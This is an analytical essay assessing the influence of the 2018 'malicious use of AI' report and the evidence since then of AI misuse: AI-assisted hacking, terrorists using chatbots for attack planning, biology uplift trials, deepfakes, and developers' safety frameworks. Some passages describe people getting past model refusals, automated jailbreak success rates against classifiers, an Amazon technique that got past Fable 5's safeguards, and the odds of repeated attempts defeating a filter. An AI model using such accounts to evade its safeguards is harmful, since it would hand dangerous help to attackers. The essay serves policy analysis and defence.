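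Verdict, a technology news site, did quote an outsider, Duncan Tait, a regional chief executive at the technology company Fujitsu. Tait agreed that governments had to work with businesses and evaluate what regulation and controls were needed. But he asked for a "measured approach" that concentrated on retraining employees and protecting jobs. Brundage and colleagues had deliberately left unemployment out of their report, so Tait was commenting on AI in general as much as on their proposals. Neither he nor anyone else in these three stories disputed the report's findings.

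### The House of Lords

A select committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, was already studying AI when the report came out. The committee published its own report, *AI in the UK*, in April 2018. It opens with an imaginary day in the life of someone surrounded by AI, who receives an email that seems to come from their partner and asks for their bank login details. They decide it is probably fake but wonder how the spammers captured their partner's writing style. A footnote to this scene cites Brundage and colleagues for the forecast that criminals would automate spear phishing.

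The committee's section on criminal misuse makes several of the same points but does not cite the report for them. For spear phishing, it relies on written evidence from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Brundage worked, so some of the report's ideas probably reached the committee directly from one of the institutions that produced it. The committee heard its witnesses between October and December 2017, before the report was public, so their statements cannot be reactions to it.

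Both reports cite the Black Hat conference survey, in which 62% of respondents expected hackers to use machine learning within a year. The committee's report instead states that they believed hackers were already doing so, which makes the threat seem more advanced.

When the committee visited Cambridge in November 2017, researchers at the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence suggested that around 1% of AI research should remain unpublished because its risks outweighed its benefits. The committee later put this to Mark Briers, who directed defence and security work at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science. Briers accepted that researchers had a duty to avoid obvious misuse, but he preferred guidelines to definitive rules. He pointed out that 3D printing can be used to make guns illicitly but has also brought major medical advances. Chris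 Hankin, a security specialist at Imperial College London, agreed, and mentioned the bounties that software companies pay for reports of flaws.

The committee was firmer than either of them. It recommended that universities and research councils refuse to fund AI research unless the applicant showed how others might misuse it and what steps would prevent this. Brundage and colleagues had also wanted researchers to think about misuse before starting a project, but had relied on researchers' sense of responsibility. A funding condition gives researchers a much stronger reason to comply, and it applies when a project is still easy to change. But it could become a formality, as Brundage and colleagues feared ethics classes might, and it would not cover company researchers who need no grant.

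The committee also made a recommendation about data poisoning. It was surprised that an interim cybersecurity strategy published by the Cabinet Office, a central government department, mentioned the opportunities of using AI but none of the risks. It asked the department to cover the risks in the final version, and called for research into protecting datasets from sabotage.

The government published a response to the committee, and AI Standards Hub's *AI in the UK* lists that response among official policy documents. Hansard (2018), the official record of Parliament, shows that the committee's chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, opened a Lords debate on its work on 19 November 2018. Because both the response and the debate addressed the committee's work, a minister could have answered all its recommendations without considering what Brundage and colleagues had proposed.

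### Congress and the Department of Homeland Security

Jack Clark, a co-author of the report, took its findings to a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee on information technology on 18 April 2018, at a hearing recorded in the House's *Game Changers* (2018). The *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2018) concentrates on ethics, the workforce, and the measurement and forecasting of AI, the last of which was close to the report's proposal on capability forecasting.

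According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, OpenAI also told the subcommittee how the authors expected cyberattacks to change unless defences improved. The magazine credited the report to the Electronic Frontier Foundation alone.

The subcommittee's leaders, the Republican Will Hurd and the Democrat Robin Kelly, published their conclusions that September in *Rise of the Machines* (Hurd and Kelly, 2018). They treated malicious use as one of four challenges, alongside jobs, privacy and bias. Their main recommendation was that the federal government spend more on research and development. They also wanted more training for workers, a review of privacy laws, and algorithms that outsiders could inspect. On public safety, they advised regulators to check first whether existing rules covered a risk.

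Hurd and Kelly expected AI to have a significant effect on cybersecurity, but they cited another witness, Ben Buchanan of Harvard, for this. They were mainly concerned with keeping the United States ahead of Russia and China. That would do little to stop criminals from copying published AI software, which was the problem that most worried Brundage and colleagues. American leadership might even help criminals if American researchers published more.

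*Rise of the Machines* is closest to the 2018 report's advice in its discussion of standards. According to *Communications of the ACM*, the paper urged the federal government to support work on standards for measuring how safe and secure AI products are. It also described the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks progress in AI, as valuable.

A partnership of officials and private-sector specialists, led by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and the Defense Intelligence Agency, made greater use of the report. DHS's *AI* (2018), the partnership's study of how standards could reduce security risks, borrows the report's three security domains and its account of how AI would change threats. A footnote refers readers to Brundage and colleagues for more detail.

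The rest of the study departs from the Cambridge report. Its team reviewed the literature and interviewed people from 19 organisations, then concentrated on AI that helps military staff make decisions. In one scenario, an enemy alters the input to an image recognition system so that it mistakes friendly forces for hostile ones. In another, a spy extracts secret training data from a virtual assistant. In the third, poisoned data prevents a system from detecting an employee who is stealing information. All three are attacks on AI systems, so the study offers little help with crimes that use AI, such as obtaining someone's bank details with an AI-written email.

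The partnership recommended cooperation between government and business, and standards flexible enough to keep up with new technology. The recommendation to cooperate resembles the 2018 report's call for policymakers and researchers to work together, but the study did not cite the report in making it.

### Doubts and objections

Few of the objections in these sources were aimed directly at Brundage and colleagues. Some nevertheless apply to their argument.

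One objection was that the threats were speculative. The Lords committee raised it about adversarial examples, such as the altered stop sign. Most known examples stopped working if somebody rotated the image or zoomed in slightly, so the committee thought it unclear how serious the problem would be outside the laboratory, though it added that recent experiments had produced more robust ones. The DHS study was less cautious, and extrapolated from a demonstration with stickers on a stop sign to risks for soldiers in a combat zone. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for red teaming is a reasonable answer to the objection, because red teaming would show which attacks work in practice and would be useful even if most of them failed.

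The vagueness of the 2018 report's recommendations is a more serious problem. The Lords committee told specific bodies to impose a condition before they paid out any money, but an official who agreed with the report's call for close collaboration would still have had to work out what to do. This may be why officials borrowed the report's descriptions of threats and wrote their own advice. Neither the Lords' section on criminal misuse nor the executive summary of *Rise of the Machines* mentions secure AI chips, central access licensing or protection for whistleblowers. The 2018 report offered these as ideas to investigate, though, and Parliament and Congress were not necessarily the right audience for that.

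The report could also have drawn attention away from harm that AI was already doing. Responding to the report, the Electronic Frontier Foundation noted that simple machine learning systems had already caused things to go "horribly wrong". Hurd and Kelly treated bias and privacy as seriously as malicious use, and Tait wanted to concentrate on jobs. None of them criticised the report for omitting these subjects, and a broader report would probably have said less about crime. But governments have limited time for AI, and stories about killer drones may take up more of it than stories about biased algorithms.

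### What the authors claimed for it

Haydn Belfield, a CSER researcher and co-author of the report, looked back on it in an undated article, probably from 2019. He wrote that it had received global media coverage, that experts in several fields had welcomed it, and that the authors had since consulted governments, companies and civil society groups about its recommendations. He also wrote that the Lords committee's report had "featured" it, though the mention was a footnote. Belfield acknowledged that the subject owed some of its publicity to the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had misused Facebook users' data.

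Belfield thought events supported the warnings about physical attacks. He cited an alleged attempt to assassinate Venezuela's president with drones, though he considered it most likely to be government propaganda, and a drone at Gatwick airport that British police failed to deal with for several days. The Gatwick case supports the report's view that drones are hard to stop, but it is weak evidence about AI because Belfield described the drone as remote-controlled. He concluded that much research and policy work remained and that there was "no time to wait".

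In a 2019 update for its management board, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) reported that Belfield and Avin had commented on the draft ethics guidelines of the EU's expert group on AI and had drawn attention to the 2018 recommendations. CSER claimed that this "helped influence" the guidelines, but the update does not identify any passage that changed as a result. The update also lists advice to a United Nations panel, the American agency that controls exports, and Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, but connects only the European submission to the 2018 report.

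The boldest claims about the report's influence are in *Existential Risk*, a case study that the University of Cambridge submitted to a national assessment of British research. Universities have a strong incentive to make such studies impressive because the assessment's results help determine their public funding. The case study mentions praise from a British minister, the commander of the Australian Defence College and a former president of the leading association of AI researchers, but quotes none of them. The official citations it names are the footnotes in the Lords and DHS documents.

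According to the case study, the report also changed how AI organisations behave. In early 2019, OpenAI delayed publishing some of its results, and the university presents this as following "the CSER recommendation". However, Brundage and colleagues had only asked whether researchers should assess risks before publication. Three of the authors had also come from OpenAI. The report may have persuaded the company, or OpenAI's staff may already have held these views and put them into the report. The university cites a testimonial from the Partnership on AI, an industry and research coalition that later worked with CSER on publication norms, but evidence from outside OpenAI can't really settle which explanation is right.

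The university also makes a smaller, better-supported claim that the report prompted a series of workshops on "epistemic security", which covered how advances in machine learning were changing propaganda and information campaigns. CSER organised them with the Alan Turing Institute and the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The workshops brought AI researchers and government scientists together to study a malicious use of AI, in line with the first of the report's four general recommendations.

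## Has the misuse it forecast happened?

Much of the forecast misuse has happened. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI. Since then, criminals, state-backed hackers and at least one large terrorist group have started using it, mostly to do familiar things faster. The forecasts look most accurate on hacking and fraud and, so far, least accurate on killer robots and on propaganda that changes what people believe.

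Tests can show that a model is able to help with an attack, and court files or interviews can show that somebody has used one this way. Neither shows how much less harm people would have suffered without AI. Governments would probably like to know that before spending money on the problem, but hardly anybody has managed to measure it. Most of the evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, after the five years that the 2018 report covered but within the decade that the university's announcement mentioned.

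### Digital security

The 2018 report forecast that AI would speed up the search for software flaws. In the final of DARPA's later AI Cyber Challenge, one AI system working alone found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software, along with some that nobody had planted.

On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. The network was hardened, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

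The test conditions favoured the attacker. The models' safeguards were off, a mistake in the setup gave the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network, whereas a real intruder would usually have to avoid detection. The test therefore doesn't show that a criminal could do the same to a well-run bank for $168, but it does make it hard to argue that AI lacks the necessary skills.

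People have already used AI in real attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a hacking group had used its Claude models for 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, and that people stepped in only for critical decisions. In May 2026, Google described an AI-assisted exploit for a zero-day flaw.

The heads of the British, American, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber security agencies, known as the Five Eyes, expected misuse to get worse. According to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026), they warned on 22 June that people could use powerful models to conduct cyberattacks within months. The article also mentions concern that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea might rapidly catch up with American AI. The warning was a forecast from agencies whose job is to look for such threats.

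Evidence from the autumn gave the forecast some support. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop (2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen. This fits the general judgement in the NCSC's annual review and is close to what Brundage and colleagues had inferred from the efficiency and scalability of AI. It also supports their assumption that the damage would depend on defences.

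Fraud is harder to count, and nobody has reliable totals for the money that people have lost because of AI. The 2018 report singled out voice imitation, and in one later experiment listeners mistook AI copies of a voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Fraudsters have used fake voices and video to impersonate executives and relatives, and some executives have sent them millions. Attacks on people's online identities, such as attempts to steal their logins, rose by 32% in the first half of 2025, and AI very likely contributed. But such a figure would also rise if detection improved, and it would be too low if embarrassed victims kept quiet.

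### Physical security

#### Boko Haram

The most detailed evidence about a terrorist group comes from northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, a different body from CSER, interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram's two main factions. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* puts the total at 57 face-to-face interviews. Juelich writes in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that she conducted them in summer 2025 and early 2026. She published the study in July. In MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she says the interviews were possible because she had worked on the group for almost a decade.

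Her interviewees named six products, including ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek. They said members had asked for help with explosives, captured weapons and battle plans, and afterwards for help working out what had gone wrong. One former fighter recalled an attack in which the group sent 200 men and lost 60. He said AI helped them learn that sending only 20 sometimes made sense. Another said AI's advice had made their bombs more powerful.

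According to HSToday, foreign jihadists, some with links to Islamic State, came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. About 30 to 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. Both factions set up special units that managed accounts and paid subscriptions. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools, so they passed questions to the unit or a commander. Trained users also found ways around the products' refusals.

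Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and she does not claim that it enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. The accounts depend on memory, and former fighters may credit AI with improvements that came from experience or from the foreign trainers who brought it. After losing 60 men, for example, a commander might have decided to send fewer even without AI. Still, interviews can reveal things that a company would struggle to see in its own records, such as when one man types a question on behalf of another. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner in *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) that companies, intelligence agencies and researchers each hold part of the evidence and have no safe way to combine it.

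*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes another case, in which Indian investigators brought charges over a bombing in Delhi in November 2025. The main suspect reportedly used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn about making a weapon. It is hard to know what ChatGPT added to the videos. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) also cites research by Broekaert and Webber, who found that documented terrorist plots involving commercial AI tools increased significantly during 2025. Some increase would be likely even if the tools were useless to terrorists, because many more people in general had started using them.

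On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported the results of a test it had run. According to Juelich, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when investigators prompted them. This is evidence that the products will provide such plans, but a plan is only a small part of an attack.

#### Drones

Brundage and colleagues worried about drones that fly in large swarms or pick out their own targets. The evidence since then mainly shows terrorists using drones, rather than AI flying them. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, who wrote the CSIS brief, say that many groups have adopted drones. Hezbollah has made them part of its campaigns, and in 2023 the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used one to drop a member into Punjab. The war in Ukraine has accelerated the use of AI in drones, and Byman and Subrahmanian think that terrorists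 could adapt ready-made image-analysis software to find targets, but they describe no case in which terrorists have done so.

Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* mentions that fighters in Nigeria asked AI how to improve the explosives they delivered by drone. They seem to have used AI for advice, which is quite different from the 2018 report's story of the cleaning robot. The war in Ukraine suggests that at least some suitable technology exists. Terrorists may find that their existing methods work well enough, since guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

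#### Biological weapons

Much of the current concern about physical harm is that a chatbot might make up for a terrorist's lack of training in biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested part of this idea in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet but not AI, and the other 77 to have access to both.

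Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods. They chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff assessing the results did not know which group had produced them.

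The main measure of success was completing the three central tasks. The researchers and a separate panel of experts and skilled forecasters had both expected AI to more than double the success rate.

| Completed the three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Panel's forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

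Five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, a difference too small to show that AI made them worse. The result doesn't rule out a useful amount of help either. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The AI group did somewhat better on smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or raised it substantially, but it probably didn't make success five times as likely. Both groups rated YouTube as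 more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching somebody handle cells teaches things that are hard to put into words.

Participants in the trial began with Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and several OpenAI models, including o3 and GPT-4.5, and could also use GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The developers' safety classifiers, which screen for dangerous material, were off. All these models are now more than a year old and considerably weaker than the ones that broke into the AI Security Institute's network. The trial is good evidence of what novices could do with AI in 2025, but much weaker evidence of what they could do in December 2026.

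The results were very different for tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. The AI models often did better alone than the novices did with their help. These results are compatible with Hong and colleagues' trial, because a chatbot can supply answers but cannot do the physical lab work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, since they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues' trial was not designed to test such people.

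Evidence on newer models is thin. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices used either Reflection's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help. That conclusion is too confident, since the trial was small, its results were not statistically significant, and the novices did no laboratory work.

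A terrorist also has to want such a weapon. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that groups which depend on local people for recruits and resources risk losing that support if they kill indiscriminately. This restraint may be weaker than it sounds, since some of Juelich's interviewees said they were open to mass-casualty weapons. Boko Haram's use of AI had nevertheless remained conventional. The need for local support would not restrain a lone attacker who hates society, or a cult such as Aum Shinrikyo, which had scientists among its members and sought biological weapons.

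### Political security

In one experiment with 8,221 people, propaganda written by AI was almost as persuasive as real examples from covert campaigns. The AI text raised agreement with its claims by 21.2 percentage points, and the real propaganda by 23. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models and found that those trained with more computing power were more persuasive. A tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 percentage points to the persuasive effect.

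Results outside the laboratory are much less dramatic. AI companies that investigated influence operations using their products found little evidence that people had shared the material widely. By one estimate, only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media was AI-generated. Neither finding is conclusive, since the companies have an interest in reporting that little happened, and the best fakes may escape detection. One plausible reason for the gap is that a phishing email goes straight to its victim, whereas a propagandist still has to attract an audience, which may also hear from the other side. AI reduces the cost of writing, but writing may never have been the main expense of propaganda.

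The civil war in Sudan is a useful test because both sides have plenty of reasons to lie. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that most disinformation there was false text or genuine material taken out of context. There were some cloned voices and fake videos, and national television shared AI-generated footage. The study also treats mistaken suspicion of deepfakes as a prominent problem. If people know that video can be faked, someone caught on camera can claim that a rival made the recording with AI. A ban on making deepfakes would not prevent that as long as people believed somebody might be breaking it.

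Terrorists also make synthetic media. Islamic State's Khorasan branch produced fake news bulletins after the March 2024 attack on Moscow's Crocus City Hall. The CSIS brief notes that an artificial presenter cannot be arrested, but also that most extremist propaganda fails and that using AI does not guarantee it will persuade anyone.

The clearest measured harm from fake images has been to private individuals. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that somebody had made intimate images of them without their consent. By one estimate, 96% of all deepfake videos online were pornographic, and the victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. Brundage and colleagues were right that people would misuse the technology, but they discussed forged video mainly as a threat to public debate, which has been a less common use.

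The report's other main political forecast was that AI would let governments make full use of the data they collected on their citizens. The technology exists. Byman and Subrahmanian describe systems that transcribe telephone calls, translate them and give each one a threat score, and others that follow vehicles from the air. They regard an AI-enabled surveillance state as a central danger for democracies, but they do not measure how many people governments have wrongly watched or arrested because of AI. This kind of misuse is especially hard to document because the government responsible usually controls the records.

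### Does AI change terrorism, or only make it cheaper?

Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin of Coventry University argued in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, that people often overstate the risk of terrorists using generative AI. They accept that terrorists increasingly use it. But they think terrorists choose tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to use, and that a chatbot mainly helps them find existing information faster.

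One example of terrorist innovation is the Provisional IRA's use of the Memopark, a Swiss timer that reminded motorists when their parking was about to expire. In the 1970s the group discovered that it could use the timers in bombs. By contrast, al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical and biological weapons but never demonstrated a serious ability to use them. Politicians warned for years about cyberterrorism, yet nobody has confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

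The CSIS brief similarly concludes that the effect of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Byman and Subrahmanian expect less capable attackers to become modestly more competent. Many attacks fail because the attacker panics or makes practical mistakes, and better information does little to prevent either.

Juelich's study came out two months after the CTC Sentinel article and weakens part of its case. Glazzard and his co-authors had cited the terrorism scholar Thomas Hegghammer's observation that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI, for lack of an operational need. They had also suggested that jihadists would distrust AI because they value traditional religious authority, but one former commander told Juelich, "God has helped us, and so will AI." They had noted that only 13% of people in Chad were online. Across the border, Boko Haram had got round poor access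 by having a few trained people with laptops answer everyone else's questions.

The sceptics' main claim still holds, however. Boko Haram was already carrying out bombings and raids before it had chatbots, and Juelich's interviewees describe doing the same things better, which can still kill more people. Introducing Juelich's article in December, Byman wrote that the group had used AI to make itself more deadly, which is consistent with his view that the changes are cumulative.

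It is also consistent with much of the 2018 report, which predicted that AI would expand existing threats by reducing the work that attacks require. The sceptics therefore disagree mostly with the report's prediction of new kinds of attack. How much the saved work helps attackers depends on what they lacked. To use invented figures, if a bombing took 500 hours of work, including 50 hours of research, an AI model that did 90% of the research would save 45 hours, or 9% of the total. In the earlier phishing example, AI cut the work on each message from two hours to 0.01 hours, a saving of 99.5%. A bomber still needs materials, money, accomplices and secrecy, so AI should increase fraud much more than it increases bombings.

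This reasoning is less reassuring about biological weapons, because lack of expertise is a larger part of what stops an attacker. The sceptics are right that attackers also need materials and practical skill, and Hong and colleagues' results support them for the models of 2025. But a small increase in the chance of a very destructive attack could matter more than a large increase in petty fraud, and nobody has published a laboratory trial as large with the strongest models of late 2026.

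Glazzard and his co-authors also warn that exaggerating the threat of AI attacks diverts money and attention from other work against terrorism, and that fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. The comparison with Iraq is weak, since testing a chatbot costs much less than a war and kills nobody. Their point about priorities is stronger. They consider AI-assisted hacking by hostile states and organised criminals potentially far more likely and more damaging than AI-assisted terrorism. The rise in attacks that Britain's cyber security agency reported that autumn gives governments a good reason to put hacking first.

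## Have AI developers adopted the safeguards it proposed?

The leading AI companies now do much of what Brundage and colleagues proposed for developers. They test their models for dangerous abilities before release, and Anthropic offers the least restricted version of its best model only to approved customers. But the companies largely decide for themselves whether their safeguards are good enough. The 2018 report also may not deserve much credit for these practices, since its authors took many of their ideas from computer security, and AI companies could have done the same without reading it.

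### Tests and thresholds

Brundage and colleagues endorsed only one specific measure, red teaming, and separately asked whether better forecasts of AI's abilities would help defenders prepare. AI companies have since combined the two in documents called safety frameworks. A framework describes a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will need once a model has it. Testers then try to find out whether each new model has that ability.

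Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

| | Known weapons | New weapons |
|---|---|---|
| What the model could do | Significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
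| What Anthropic plans to do | Filter requests and answers, exempt only trusted users, keep testing the filters, and protect the model from theft | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of request, and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the threats |
| What it thinks every developer should show | That individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | The same for well-funded and well-staffed groups |

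For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date is sensible because each model might otherwise look like a small improvement on the last, even if the improvements together had become very dangerous.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the tests it ran before releasing the model in September, shows how the company applies these thresholds. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. It acknowledged "some uncertainty" about this.

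In November, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes some of the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants used the model on research tasks, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of the 16 people who did that task, 13 said they could not have finished it within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. The time savings are based on guesses about how long the work would take without AI, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial like Hong and colleagues', though they concern a much newer model.

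Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, but he complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what score would have crossed it. He also doubted that these tests would reveal a sudden advance before it happened. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. This lack of detail is a serious weakness, because Anthropic makes that decision about models it also makes money by selling.

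OpenAI and Google DeepMind have frameworks of the same kind. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two thresholds. A model that reached "High" needed safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels" and links them to limits on what users can do and to protection against model theft.

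Anthropic has also withdrawn its promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it won't commit to the industry-wide standards alone. Anthropic argues that the danger depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The worry is reasonable, but every other company could make the same argument, and then none would ever stop. Anthropic partly addresses this problem with conditional commitments, which say it aims to meet the stricter standards if it can be confident that its main competitors are doing so too.

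Brundage and colleagues asked whether companies that signed ethical standards should have to report on compliance. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish reports on the risks of its models, and the company aims to have independent outsiders review them. It also publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, though it does not treat these goals as hard commitments.

Another way to forecast misuse is to imagine an attack and work backwards. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Stephen Casper, Juelich and their co-authors published in October 2026, examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might contribute to such an attack. It includes two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about how the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack of this kind may happen, worded so that events could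 prove them wrong. They improve on some of the 2018 forecasts, whose success depends partly on the period chosen. But predictions about the first attack are hard to check until it happens, so developers can't yet be sure that they are guarding against the right mistakes.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Brundage and colleagues asked whether companies should keep AI systems on their own computers and limit what customers could do with them, and whether trusted organisations could share dangerous tools among themselves. Anthropic now does something like both with a single model.

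Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it.

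Anthropic uses filters to identify dangerous requests to Fable. When a filter flags a request, a less capable model usually answers instead, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. In most Claude applications, Opus 4.8 answers flagged cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests. Businesses that build their own software on Fable have to set up this fallback themselves. The fallback means that honest customers whose requests look suspicious can still get some help, but it protects people only if the weaker model is safe enough. AI companies' idea of a weak model also changes quickly. In June, for example, Opus 4.8 was Anthropic's most capable model after Fable 5.

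Brundage and colleagues pointed out that a provider often can't tell from a request what the sender intends. The arrangement partly solves this problem because Anthropic also checks who is asking. However, a criminal might get a job with an approved customer or steal its account.

Monitoring should help to catch such people. Anthropic stores data from both models for 30 days by default to look for misuse, and is preparing a system to monitor data kept on a customer's own infrastructure. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that, until that system is ready, eligible members of the cybersecurity programme can keep any existing agreement that Anthropic will retain none of their data. Anthropic may therefore monitor some customers with unusually permissive access less than ordinary ones. It has at least vetted them, and a security firm has good reasons for not letting another company store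 its clients' secrets.

The division began with an earlier version of the model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that without safeguards, people could use Fable 5 to cause serious damage, especially through hacking. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5 to a small group of infrastructure providers and network defenders through Project Glasswing, in collaboration with the US government. This closely resembles the selective sharing that the 2018 report described, except that the members didn't have to trust each other with their own secrets, because one company owned the tool and could withdraw it.

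Brundage and colleagues also wanted AI defences to reach organisations that could not develop their own. Only approved customers can use Mythos 5.1 directly, but Anthropic offers Claude Security, which runs on the model, to all customers on its Enterprise plan. This spreads some of the benefit, but probably not to the individuals and small firms that Brundage and colleagues worried about most.

A company that controls access can still abuse its own system. Anthropic thinks developers should eventually restrict even their chief executives, so that no insider could use a model to cause a catastrophe. It recommends this only for models that can automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons development and AI. The Oxford workshop participants who most feared concentration of power might want such restrictions sooner.

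### How well do the filters work?

Anthropic's policy promises filters at least as robust as its first "constitutional classifiers", AI programs trained on written rules about which content to allow. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested these in *Constitutional Classifiers*. In an automated test with 10,000 prompts designed to extract harmful answers, 86% succeeded against a model without the filters and 4.4% against the same model with them. The filters raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but made the model about 24% more expensive to run. People had spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier version without finding a single method that worked on all the forbidden questions, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

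Researchers at Amazon found a technique that made Fable 5 identify software flaws its safeguards should have stopped it from finding, and in one case provide a way to exploit one. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that this prompted American export controls, and that Anthropic suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 19 days after imposing them. Anthropic then brought Fable 5 back with a new filter that it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. It also reported that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had called the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

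The 99% figure concerns one technique that Anthropic already knew about, so it doesn't show how well the filter would work against a method nobody had reported. An attacker can also try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a method that fails once may fail every time, but the calculation still shows why a company should also watch for accounts that keep trying.

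Filters have to be extremely accurate because most customers are honest. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of every million requests are harmful. A filter that caught 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

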